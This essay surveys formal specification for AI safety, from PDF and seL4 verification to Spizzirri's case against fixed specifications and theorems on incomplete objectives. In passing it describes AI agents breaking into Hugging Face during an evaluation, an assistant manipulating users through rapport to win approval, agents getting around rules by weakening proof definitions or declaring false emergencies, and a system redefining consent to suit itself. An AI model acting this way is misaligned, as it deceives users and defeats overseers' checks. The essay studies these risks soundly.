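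Galois's specification was neither *descriptive* nor *normative*. A descriptive specification matches what existing PDF readers do, but no single definition could match them all because their behaviours conflict. A normative specification defines what readers ought to do, so any deviation is a bug. The researchers did not think theirs captured correct behaviour, so a reader that deviated from it was not necessarily at fault. The specification gave a definite verdict on every file, but the industry had no reason to accept those verdicts as correct.

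People can write a precise definition if they are willing to define something smaller. Anantharaman and colleagues used Caradoc, a tool based on a restricted version of PDF that has a formal grammar and that other researchers had designed to reduce ambiguity. Even with its checks relaxed, Caradoc was too strict compared with other PDF tools. As is usual with a conservative condition, it rejects files that people want to open.

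DARPA and the PDF Association give a more positive account of SafeDocs. DARPA says the research radically improved software's ability to reject invalid and malicious data without affecting key functionality. The PDF Association points to its Arlington PDF Model, which contains more than 5,000 machine-readable rules and led to several changes in the PDF standard. DARPA was the sponsor and the association a contractor, so both had reasons to stress the successes. But their account is compatible with Galois's, because partial formal models removed errors and ambiguities even though no full specification that everybody accepts emerged.

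PDF has decades of old files and dozens of viewers that nobody can force to change, a difficulty that a new AI system may not have. A hospital, for example, can decide what its own agent counts as consent. But defining harm involves moral convictions, which hardly anyone has about PDF features such as inline images. If commercial incentives were enough to prevent an agreed definition of PDF, agreeing on a definition of "harm" for a general assistant will be harder still.

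The essay also describes conversations with clients which suggest that a safety requirement may not already exist in somebody's head, ready to be translated, as people often assume. When asked whether a specification should permit some behaviour, clients would say that they hadn't thought about that situation. When told that their system deviated from its documentation, they would say that it didn't matter, or that they had changed it six months earlier. These clients had to form a view before anyone could specify it, and many didn't see why they should.

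### What a proof about a model leaves out

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mainly answers two critics. One of them, Andrew Dickson, objects that proofs can only be about simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the craft that landed the rover Perseverance on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson adds that a proof about physical events would need detailed data on the initial state of everything relevant.

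Nora Ammann, who wrote the reply, accepts that the guarantees are about models, but answers that a sound overapproximation is enough and that complete initial data are necessary only for exact predictions. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs made the simulation accurate enough for the robot to beat most people.

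But the robot is weak evidence for proofs, because it shows that a crude model can support good performance, while Dickson's objection is about guarantees. Ammann notes that the springs have no certified error bound. A robot that misjudges one ball in fifty can still win most of its matches, but a proof that it never misjudges a ball would be false.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, says he quite likes formal verification but sees gaps in what it covers. *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the *property*, which is what should always or never be true, from the *specification*, which describes what the system is meant to do, the *implementation*, which does it, and reality. In the hospital, the property could be that no record leaves without genuine consent. The specification could be that the agent releases a record when the log contains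 a valid consent. The implementation may have a bug, and in reality the patient may have withdrawn her consent by phone. Verification can close the gap between the specification and the implementation, but not the gap between the property and the specification or between the implementation and reality.

In his view, guaranteed safe AI has moved the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spend that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why they believe it will or won't.

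Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the weights of AI models, the billions of numbers that determine their behaviour, are far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but says her approach does not depend on verifying the weights, because its guarantees are about the formal world model rather than the large AI system. The objection is more serious for Singh and Chawla, who want to prove properties of the trained model itself.

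Critics object that a formal text won't capture what people mean by safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that most rival approaches have the same gap, as Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, and adds that in those approaches the gap is hidden. When a developer trains a model on a written constitution, it isn't clear how the text affects the model's behaviour. Different people can at least inspect a formal specification. Ammann also expects AI systems to help by finding counterexamples to a specification.

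Both points are correct but limited. A counterexample helps only if the person who sees it can tell whether the behaviour is acceptable, and Galois's clients often couldn't. The comparison with rival approaches is limited because a developer who relies on testing and a constitution does not normally claim to have a guarantee. Anyone who does claim one needs to show that the gap is small, not just that other approaches share it.

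### Concepts nobody can define and events nobody has listed

Some requirements are easy to state but give an engineer nothing to check. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* uses the example "Return only images that contain stop signs". This task has no *actionable* specification, meaning one that picks out all and only the images with stop signs. Berry concludes that a formal mathematical specification of such a task is impossible. He proposes to specify an AI system by a set of measures, their acceptable values, and the facts about its context that explain why those values are acceptable.

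Suppose a system searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, and 190 of those really contain one. Two common measures are:

- **Recall**, the share of correct images that the system finds: 190 ÷ 200 = 95 percent.
- **Precision**, the share of returned images that are correct: 190 ÷ 400 = 47.5 percent.

These results may be good enough for people who want the images as training data. They can remove the 210 wrong ones by hand, and checking 400 images takes less time than checking 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check, so the car would keep braking for signs that aren't there, and other cars could run into it. A system that is acceptable for one use can therefore be dangerous in another, even with the same scores.

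Berry suggests using human performance as the threshold, which he puts at about 99 percent for both measures, though he says that this needs testing. He also borrows a formula from Zave and Jackson, two researchers in requirements engineering:

**D, S ⊢ R**

Assumptions about the surroundings (D) and the specification (S) must together imply the requirement (R). D and R are about the real world, so whether the system meets its requirement is an empirical question, not a purely logical one. Someone must also judge what to do if one measure just misses its threshold and all the others pass.

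The conclusion that formal specification is impossible here is too strong, because "recall of at least 99 percent on this labelled collection" is precise enough for a machine to check. But nobody can write a formula for "stop sign", so people have to supply the labels, and the result is only informative about similar images. Ammann's reply that specifications can be specific to a context fits Berry's example well, since the context determined whether the scores were acceptable. A proof about the whole car that assumes the measured error rate would be no more reliable than that measurement.

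Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objects that open environments also contain things that, unlike stop signs, nobody has included in the model. In a comment quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he argues that safety in an open world is unprovable because a proof would need a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. The objection applies directly to Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, because ε has to include the chance of events that nobody has thought of, and past data are a poor guide to those.

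Traditional safety engineering starts by defining the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) calls for systems in open worlds to detect anomalies, near misses and departures from those conditions, and for engineers to keep redesigning those systems.

Ammann answers that safety is narrower than human preference and points to reach-avoid problems and backup controllers. How much these help depends on the rule. "The drone stays out of the airspace over the school" refers only to the drone's position, so it still makes sense if a new kind of aircraft appears. "The drone doesn't hit anything" depends on whether the drone's sensors detect a kind of object they haven't encountered before. The backup controller has the same problem, because the check that it can still recover also relies on the model.

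### Scope and feasibility

Ammann thinks her approach suits domains that scientists understand well and in which small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. She concedes that it isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety "seems intractable".

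That is a large concession, since chatbots are how most people encounter advanced AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the danger she describes, that the systems she has in mind may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. In the comments, a reader with a background in program synthesis asked how anyone could write a specification that forbids this.

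The post offers a partial answer, which is to limit what the AI can communicate. Suppose a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information and has little room for manipulation. Most practical tasks have several acceptable solutions, though. If the AI can choose among 1,024 acceptable hospital rotas, its choice can carry ten bits. Ammann would allow some choice of this kind, up to a limit. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows how many bits are safe, and that even the time the AI takes to answer could carry information. Such a system avoids having to define manipulation, but it can't hold a conversation.

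Hatfield-Dodds replied in the same comments that advocates of guaranteed safe AI defend its feasibility by pointing to well-understood, closed domains and excluding natural language, but argue for its importance by saying that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledged that these arguments often come from different people. Ammann states the limits of her claim openly, so his criticism applies more to the combined case than to her.

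Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's, argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit its flaws. He also claimed that an AI system that accepts only formal problem statements, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem humans want solved. He and Galois disagree most sharply on this second claim, because Galois holds that most of what people want has no formal statement. If Omohundro is right about the danger of unproven systems, the lack of formal specifications is more worrying, but the specifications are still just as hard to write.

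The argument about biological safety shows how the two questions get mixed up. Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring machines to prove that the genetic material they make is safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he had not proposed this. He wanted experts to approve a list of safe sequences and the machine to refuse everything else. Hatfield-Dodds was disputing feasibility, and Omohundro answered by narrowing the requirement to a check against a list, which leaves the experts to decide which sequences are safe.

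Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about how much of the danger from AI lies in domains where formal specification is plausible. Ammann argues that many narrow applications would add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do, whatever its goals. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes better software security but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda. He also expects developers to keep using machine learning wherever it outperforms explicit software, which would leave the risks of those systems in place. Galois's traits support Hatfield-Dodds's position on general assistants, but they don't weaken Ammann's point about infrastructure, because much infrastructure runs on the kind of software that engineers already know how to specify.

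Feasibility is in dispute even in the domains Ammann chose. She believes AI assistance will make it possible to build models of power grids and supply chains that are both sound and precise enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that such models are feasible "risible" and the whole approach "vaporware", though he said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. Another reader thought "vaporware" was unfair, since Dalrymple and colleagues' paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way. ARIA has since dropped its planned funding round for applications that control physical systems, so a demonstration that could settle the dispute is now less likely to come from ARIA.

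## The case against fixing a specification too early

Another objection is that even if people can write a usable specification, it is a mistake to stop revising it. A specification reaches *closure* when it stops changing in response to what it governs. Closure can affect the specification's *content*, meaning what it forbids and in which terms, or the *procedure* around it, meaning who may amend the text, how people test compliance, and what triggers a review.

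Suppose the hospital's rule counts a click on "I agree" as consent. This works well enough while patients fill in a form at reception. A year later, the agent chats with patients for weeks about their treatment and asks for consent along the way. The rule still counts clicks, because the hospital fixed its definition of consent too early.

The hospital can also fix the review procedure too early. Suppose a clerk compares 20 releases a month with the log, and the hospital reviews the rule only if the clerk finds a violation. Twenty is a good sample if the agent makes 30 releases a month, but a poor one if it makes 3,000. A withdrawal made by phone that never reaches the log can't trigger a review, however many releases the clerk checks. The hospital may therefore not find out that a well-written rule has stopped working.

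### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the philosophical case against closure. His target is any method that optimises an AI system towards a fixed statement of human values, whether that is a reward function, a set of learned preferences or a written constitution. He relies on three premises:

- **Facts about behaviour don't settle what is right.** This goes back to the philosopher David Hume. A patient who clicks "I agree" may have thought carefully, misread the screen or just wanted to be left alone. The click is the same in each case, and collecting more clicks doesn't tell the hospital which ones it ought to honour.
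- **Values conflict and have no common scale.** Following Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that no formula can rank all values correctly.
- **A capable system changes the world its rules describe.** Spizzirri calls this the *extended frame problem*, after an old puzzle about how a program can know what an action changes and what it leaves alone. He thinks the terms in the rules can change their meaning, so new data expressed in the old terms won't fix them.

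Researchers have proposed a remedy for each problem. Spizzirri argues that each remedy needs something that another premise denies.

| Remedy | What it needs | Why it fails, according to Spizzirri |
|---|---|---|
| Learn values from more behaviour | Behaviour that reveals stable values | People's values conflict, so the data contain the conflicts too |
| Pursue several objectives instead of one | Objectives that keep their meaning | Deployment changes what the objectives mean |
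| Keep collecting data | Concepts that fit the new situation | People's new answers still use the old concepts |

He gives two examples of terms whose meaning changes after deployment. In the first, developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. In the second, an assistant must get a user's explicit approval before it does anything important. It becomes part of the user's life and builds an emotional rapport, because trusting users are easier to assist. The user then approves things they would otherwise have refused.

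Spizzirri's alternative is an *open specification*, which the system keeps revising in response to its dealings with people and the consequences of its actions. He argues that frequent retraining is not enough, because the system still optimises a fixed target between updates. He distinguishes four things that can close: the model's weights, its objective, human oversight and the concepts through which the system interprets values. He calls a system closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its weights keep changing. He describes his prediction as an empirical wager and doesn't claim to have proved that every closed method must fail.

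### Does the conclusion follow?

Only the third premise is about change over time. The other two describe problems that would exist as soon as the specification was written and would remain if it stayed open. Spizzirri concedes that an open specification doesn't solve Hume's problem and that the system would still have to choose between conflicting values whenever it acts. The case specifically against closing a specification therefore depends mostly on the claim that deployment changes what terms mean.

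The premise about behaviour also applies less to rules that people write than to values that a system learns. The hospital decides that consent matters and writes a rule, rather than inferring it from clicks. Spizzirri answers that training on a written constitution only teaches a model which outputs count as compliant, not what the principles mean. But that is a worry about non-compliance, and revising the text wouldn't help. His main empirical evidence is a 2025 finding by Lynch and colleagues, as he reports it, that models with tools and more autonomy misbehaved far more often than supervised tests had suggested. This fits his theory, but it would also fit models failing to follow a good specification.

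His two examples are less clear than they look. He says that the distinction between explicit approval and unmanipulated consent did not exist when the developers wrote the rule, yet European data protection law already required consent to be freely given. On that reading, the concept of consent didn't change, and the assistant's behaviour showed that a click had always been a poor substitute for it. People also knew long before AI that a convincing explanation can be false. But a weaker version of his claim is enough for practical purposes. Drafters have little reason to write down such a distinction until a system makes it matter, and they can't anticipate every case.

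The argument's weakest step is from "somebody must be able to revise the concepts" to "the system itself must revise them". The hospital can add the recipient of a record to its rule without the agent learning anything. Spizzirri would say this only replaces one fixed snapshot with a newer one. But he also says that frequent updates can keep the gap between text and reality tolerable, and that the danger comes when a system exploits the gap faster than the updates close it. If so, the speed of revision matters a great deal, and a yearly review may be enough for a system that changes little.

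Spizzirri limits his argument to autonomous systems. He thinks closed specifications are often adequate for "tool systems", which are bounded, specific to a task and monitored from outside. This would exempt most of the narrow safety properties that engineers have specified so far. But the vocabulary of a rule seems to matter more than the system's autonomy. The consent example applies to the hospital's rule even though the agent has only one job, while "stay out of this airspace" would still make sense for a very autonomous drone. Map coordinates keep their meaning whatever the drone does, but the meaning of words like *consent* and *harm* depends on how people think and behave, which a system that deals with people can change.

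### Vagueness and dissent

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, start from the vagueness of words like "safe", which is there even if nothing changes. They use the old puzzle of the heap: if someone removes grains of sand one by one, when does a heap stop being a heap? The hospital faces a similar question about how many reminders turn a request for consent into pressure. Dobbe and colleagues describe three views of such questions:

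- There is a precise answer, but nobody knows it yet. On this view, the hospital should study patients' preferences until it finds the number.
- No fact could settle the answer. The people affected should then be able to reject the hospital's definition altogether.
- The answer depends on what a community agrees to call pressure. Developers who take this view tend to look for definitions that produce equitable outcomes across groups.

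They think each view leaves something out and that mathematics alone can't resolve the vagueness. A formula can enforce a limit of three reminders, but it gives no reason to choose three rather than four.

The hospital may still be right to set a limit, since even an arbitrary one can protect patients. Dobbe and colleagues accept that someone has to draw boundaries, but they object to formal approaches that settle content and procedure together at the start and treat both as finished.

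They want developers to create channels for *dissent*, by which they mean feedback that falls outside what the designers expected and challenges the basis of the specification. A survey that asks patients whether they prefer consent requests by email or by text can't register the view that the agent shouldn't handle their records at all. The channels should exist throughout development:

1. When people define the problem, they have to decide who takes part and who has the power to decide.
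2. When developers choose what the system represents, those affected should be able to challenge what is missing, such as the recipient of a record.
3. When developers optimise and test the system, they should check it against its specification and also in real use, where people may raise concerns that the specification doesn't cover.
4. When the system is in use, people need *exit*, the ability to leave without undue risk, and *voice*, the ability to get it changed. If there is only one hospital in town, patients have little chance of exit, so voice matters more.

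If the disagreement persists, not building the system should remain an option.

Dobbe and colleagues also suggest that developers settle a question in advance only if the system couldn't operate successfully without an answer, and leave other questions to the people affected. The hospital has to decide before launch whether a surgeon may get an unconscious patient's record, but it can decide later whether patients should receive a message after every release of their records. This is a sensible starting point, though people may disagree about what counts as successful operation. The framework is conceptual, so it isn't evidence that channels for dissent would reveal a bad rule sooner than ordinary complaints would.

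### How quickly safety rules changed in 2026

The safety policies of AI companies give some idea of how fast such texts change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI systems. The changelog lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic describes the February version as a comprehensive rewrite and the policy as a living document. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of use had taught it a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

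The rewrite changed central commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. It also made procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the rewrite had dropped the promise to pause. Much of the current text covers procedure, such as when to publish risk reports and how to select external reviewers.

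In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The next month, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI would revise its rules after the break-in.

Both companies' rules are written in natural language and mainly set out what the company should do, whereas a formal specification defines which behaviours of a system are allowed. They therefore can't show how quickly a formal specification would become outdated. The number of versions is also a crude measure, because some changes are small edits for style and clarity. A revision doesn't always mean that the old text was wrong, since a company may drop a promise either because it has learned something or because the promise has become burdensome. Still, a team that had spent two years proving compliance with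 Anthropic's 2024 safeguards would have found in 2026 that the policy had changed.

### Reasons to keep a text fixed

Some safety requirements hardly change. People have long wanted computers to stop one program from reading or altering another's data without permission. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe their proofs that the seL4 kernel enforces both restrictions, which they call classic security properties. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, report that since the project began, the kernel has gone from one processor architecture to three, and its proofs from 200,000 lines to a million.

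A formal specification may have to change even when the requirement stays the same. The kernel's original specification left some choices open, and a program might have learned another program's secrets from how the kernel made those choices. Confidentiality was an old requirement, but to prove it, Klein and colleagues had to rewrite the specification so that it determined those choices.

Auditors need a text that stays fixed while they apply it. If the hospital could change the rule after seeing the log, it could make any log pass. Similarly, a company that pauses because its competitor has promised to do the same will lose out if the competitor can delete the promise. But the wording can still be open to revision under a fixed procedure that records which version applied on which date and prevents either company from amending the agreement alone.

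Letting the governed system influence its own specification is also dangerous. Suppose the assistant in Spizzirri's example could revise its concept of consent through its dealings with users. If users trust it, keep approving its actions and say they are happy, the assistant could easily conclude that this is what consent means. Its new specification would then permit the manipulation that the revision was supposed to catch. A rule that counts clicks is crude, but the assistant can't change it for its own convenience.

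Spizzirri acknowledges that an open system could be manipulated or could drift towards goals that serve only its own purposes. He argues that people can manage these risks by watching the system develop, as adults do with children. But he also argues that good behaviour under observation doesn't show whether a system has genuine values or only imitates them, and he admits he doesn't yet have a test to distinguish the two. Observers of an open system would face the same problem. He also leaves open whether people can monitor such a system without fixing another specification for the monitoring.

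### Formal Raising

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes a way to make values explicit and checkable while leaving people free to change them. It builds on "model raising", the idea that an AI model should learn values along with its abilities from the start of training. Some of these values would be represented as formal properties, each with a priority. A property can be *hard*, meaning no lower-priority benefit can justify violating it.

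The system then compares possible actions:

1. It checks which properties each action violates.
2. It rejects any action that violates a hard property if there is an alternative that violates none.
3. It compares the remaining actions at the highest priority and works downwards. At the first priority where they differ, the action with fewer violations wins.
4. If they don't differ at any priority, it reports that the specification can't decide, so that people can settle the case or add a property.

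Drechsler and Plump wrote a demonstration program in C. Their example priorities are 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The method can be applied to the surgeon who needs an unconscious patient's record. This table adds an option in which the agent sends the surgeon the whole ward's files.

| Action | Violates protection of life (100) | Violates privacy (40) |
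|---|---|---|
| Withhold the record | Yes | No |
| Send the patient's record | No | Yes |
| Send the whole ward's records | No | Yes |

Sending the patient's record ranks above withholding it because the two actions already differ at priority 100. Nobody had to write an exception for emergencies, and the program still reports that the agent violated privacy. If another hospital disagrees with the priorities, it can change them without changing the program.

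The program gives the same result for sending one record as for sending the whole ward's, because each property is either violated or not. The hospital could add a property against releasing more than necessary, but only after someone noticed that it was missing. The strict order also lets a single violation at priority 100 outweigh everything below it, so someone has to decide how likely a death must be before an action counts as endangering life. Drechsler and Plump suggest that later versions could use thresholds or partial orders.

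Drechsler and Plump also make clear that the guarantees depend on a correct description of the situation. If the system labels a manipulative message as harmless, the program will reason correctly from that false label. The demonstrator only compares actions that already have such labels. They outline how its results could provide training examples and feedback for a model, but they haven't trained one this way. They consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary large language models with current techniques.

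Drechsler and Plump propose a versioned specification whose content can change but whose procedure for changes is protected. They suggest that only authenticated teachers may change the priorities and that untrusted input must never modify the specification. Spizzirri would probably call this closed, because the system can't revise its own concepts. But that restriction is useful if the system would benefit from a looser rule.

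### Revising a rule step by step

Suppose the hospital wants consent to name the recipient of a record. It could introduce the new version as follows:

1. An authorised person proposes the new text while the old one stays in force.
2. Software looks for traces on which the two versions disagree, and people decide which verdict they want.
3. The verifier checks the agent against the new text.
4. The hospital switches on a set date and records which version applied to each release.

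The seL4 developers have automated part of this bookkeeping. According to Klein and Kolanski, their system checks the proofs after changes and records which proof version applies to which code version.

Even a careful switch to a new rule can produce odd results. Suppose a patient consented in March under the old rule, which didn't require naming a recipient, and the new rule takes effect in April. In May a surgeon requests the record. The new rule requires a consent that names the surgeon, and the patient's doesn't, so the request is denied. In effect, every old consent that names no recipient expired when the new rule began. The hospital needs a transition rule, for example that old consents remain valid for another 90 days for staff treating the patient.

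Another option is to plan for some changes by declaring exceptions in advance. With ∨ for "or", a rule with an exception for emergencies would be:

**G( release → ((¬withdrawn S consent) ∨ emergency) )**

Every trace that satisfies the old rule also satisfies the new one, so any proof that an agent meets the old rule still holds for that agent under the new rule. Adding recipients makes the rule stricter, so the hospital needs a new proof. Loosening a rule therefore takes less work than tightening it, which could tempt a busy hospital to add exceptions. If the agent can decide that there is an emergency, it can also get around the rule at any time.

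The hospital can also give its approval an expiry date. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed limited periods of deployment to keep the world model's errors from accumulating, and the same date can force the hospital to review the rule's wording even if the clerk has found no violations. If nobody renews the approval, the agent stops releasing records and staff take over. But if the periods are too short, people may start to renew the approval without reading the rule.

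When the rule, the system or the world model changes, engineers may also have to repair the proof. They rerun it, find the steps that no longer work, and either prove them another way or replace an assumption that has become false.

### What it costs to repair proofs

Klein and colleagues kept unusually detailed records of the work on seL4. They estimate some of the figures and counted others week by week.

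| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving that it works as specified | About 20 person-years |
| Verifying a large optimisation of how programs exchange messages | 5 person-months |
| Verifying a small optimisation that took a day to write | 2–3 days |
| Making the specification deterministic and repairing the proofs | 18.5 person-months |
| Proving confidentiality | 20.4 person-months |

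Changing the code could take fairly little work, but changing the specification took almost as much as proving the new security property. This suggests that revising formal specifications often would be laborious, though it is only one case and the change was unusually deep. Some of the original 20 person-years also went into reusable tools, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

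The work of redoing proofs leaves some improvements unverified. The fastest version of seL4's message-passing code took 188 processor cycles, but the fastest verified version took 227. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster one, but said that such gains were often too small, or too specific to one processor, to justify the work. Developers could try changes in an experimental branch, but they had to discuss changes to the main kernel with the verification team first, because those changes meant repairing the proofs.

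Engineers can make proofs easier to maintain. The seL4 security proofs refer to the abstract specification, so many code optimisations don't affect them. But Klein and Kolanski warn that the cost can be high if a change breaks the abstraction. They conclude that high assurance still takes time and isn't cheap, but is commercially viable. They had a stake in this conclusion because they had founded a company on that belief.

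AI has become better at writing such proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The model received the relevant definitions and previously proved lemmas, and producing these is a large part of the work in a new project. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two general-purpose models failed to prove a sample seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of feedback on their errors.

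*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested AI models on systems software written in Rust. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 could prove most individual functions correct when a good specification already existed. But there was no evidence that they could turn a project's overall goal into the right specification for each function, and cost remained a problem. Newer models may do better, but these studies measure how often a model finds a proof, not what it costs to keep a verified system up to date.

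*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a better example of maintenance. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. It sorts data by age and usually checks only the newer data. The original proof assumed that older data never pointed to newer data, which was true as long as programs couldn't change data after creating it. Once they could, the assumption became false, and the collector might have discarded data still in use. Developers therefore made the collector keep a list of all pointers from older to newer data, and the proof had to rely on that list instead.

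Wang used OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming agent, to repair the proof between 22 April and 3 May 2026. The repair took 59.3 hours of active work by the agent and 415 prompts from people. People had also done substantial work on the new version before then, starting in November 2024. Codex proposed the new assumption, that every pointer from older to newer data is on the list, and Wang judged it to be the right one. The case suggests that AI can take over much of the tedious work, but Wang didn't run a controlled comparison and doesn't claim to have measured how much total effort it saved.

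The proof seemed finished on 29 April, when the proof checker accepted the main theorem. An audit found the most important error two days later. The collector's specification still contained an assumption from the earlier version, that older data never pointed to newer data. The proof was logically correct, but it applied to the actual program only when that assumption held, and the new version was meant to handle cases where it didn't.

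Early in the repair, Wang had limited what Codex could change. It could add or change lemmas, but new or changed definitions required discussion, and new preconditions needed evidence that the program required them. A proof checker will accept a valid proof whether the AI agent found a better argument or weakened what it had to prove. If the hospital used its records agent to repair the proofs about the agent's own behaviour, the agent would need the same restrictions, because changing the definition of *consent* might be the easiest repair.

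## Whether a specification can be complete in principle

Several researchers argue that correcting a specification one mistake at a time could never make it complete, and some offer proofs. Such a proof might show that no formal text permits only what people find acceptable, which would be a limit on specification itself. Or it might show only that nobody can always find out whether a system complies with a text, which would be a limit on verification. The second kind of limit is easy to mistake for the first. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 impossibility results that bear on AI, and they warn that some are very specific or rest on implicit assumptions.

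### What an objective leaves out

The formal argument from omitted variables originates in a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The theorem formalizes an old worry, illustrated by King Midas, who starved because his wish for everything he touched to turn to gold made no exception for food. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything. A machine then maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

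Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the machine's objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

Suppose the hospital's agent divides 12 hours of staff time among answering requests (x), correcting errors in records (y) and checking that consents are genuine (z). The true value is √x + √y + √z, so each further hour on a job adds less than the one before.

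| What the agent maximises | Hours (x, y, z) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| √x + √y + √z | (4, 4, 4) | 6.00 |
| √x + √y | (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 |
| √x + √y, with the rule z ≥ 3 | (4.5, 4.5, 3) | 5.97 |
| √x + √y, with the rule z ≥ 1 | (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 5.69 |
| √x + √y, with the rule z ≥ 6 | (3, 3, 6) | 5.91 |
| √x + √y + 0.1√z | (5.97, 5.97, 0.06) | 5.13 |

Leaving out the third job causes a loss of 1.10. The rule z ≥ 3 recovers 98 percent of that loss, even though it is crude and nobody worked out the ideal number of hours. A minimum of one or six hours also recovers most of it. The objective in the last row includes all three jobs but gives one too little weight, and it does worse than any of the crude rules.

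However, somebody has to think of z before anyone can write a rule about it. Suppose nobody thought of a fourth job, such as telling patients about leaks, which has the same square-root value. The best division is then three hours for each job, worth 6.93. The rule z ≥ 3 still produces 4.5, 4.5 and 3 hours, with nothing for the fourth job, and the value stays at 5.97.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising a fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute that the objective omits must be able to fall far enough.

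The hospital illustration doesn't meet these conditions, because its value can't fall below zero. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem excludes every value function with a floor, although optimisation can do damage in those cases too. It also doesn't follow that the machine leaves people worse off than before. If the hospital had been spending only two hours on each job, for a value of 4.24, even optimising the objective that ignores z would raise that value.

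Neth proposes a different condition, that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and that today's world is better than every possible world where that attribute is at its minimum. The hospital meets this condition if it already spends some time on z and its current value is above 4.90. Like the original theorem, Neth's argument is about where optimisation ends up, not how soon it gets there.

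These results give a more precise form of *Goodhart's law*, the claim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as unproven in their table, and it has exceptions. In one of Neth's examples, five units are divided between two goods, and a unit of the second is worth twice as much as a unit of the first. An objective that counts only the second good therefore still produces the best overall result.

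A specification that mentions every attribute can still be unsafe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how often a machine's values may differ from people's before a catastrophe becomes possible. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, and people rate the four possible combinations 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An agent can agree with people on the first three and still rate the crash highest, at 1.0. If people rate no state as perfect, a single wrong rating can always make the agent prefer the worst one. With 20 switches there are about a million combinations, so an error rate of one in a million could be too high.

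The theorem concerns the worst possible error. An agent that misjudged one of the harmless combinations would not cause a crash, and the theorem doesn't establish which mistakes training tends to produce. It also assumes ever stronger optimisation, so Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation. One such design, the *quantilizer*, picks an action from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best.

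A wrong weight can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate goal on the way to a final one. Suppose reaching the final goal earns a reward of 100, after which the agent must spend 1,000 steps in a state that earns nothing. If the objective mistakenly gives a reward of 5 per step at the intermediate goal, the agent earns the most by staying there forever.

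All of this concerns a machine that maximises an objective, whereas a system can satisfy a safety specification completely and then stop. But an agent usually has another objective too, and it may do only the minimum that the specification requires, as when it gives z exactly three hours. A formal rule against turning both railway switches would prevent the crash whatever the agent's values are, but only if someone had thought to include it.

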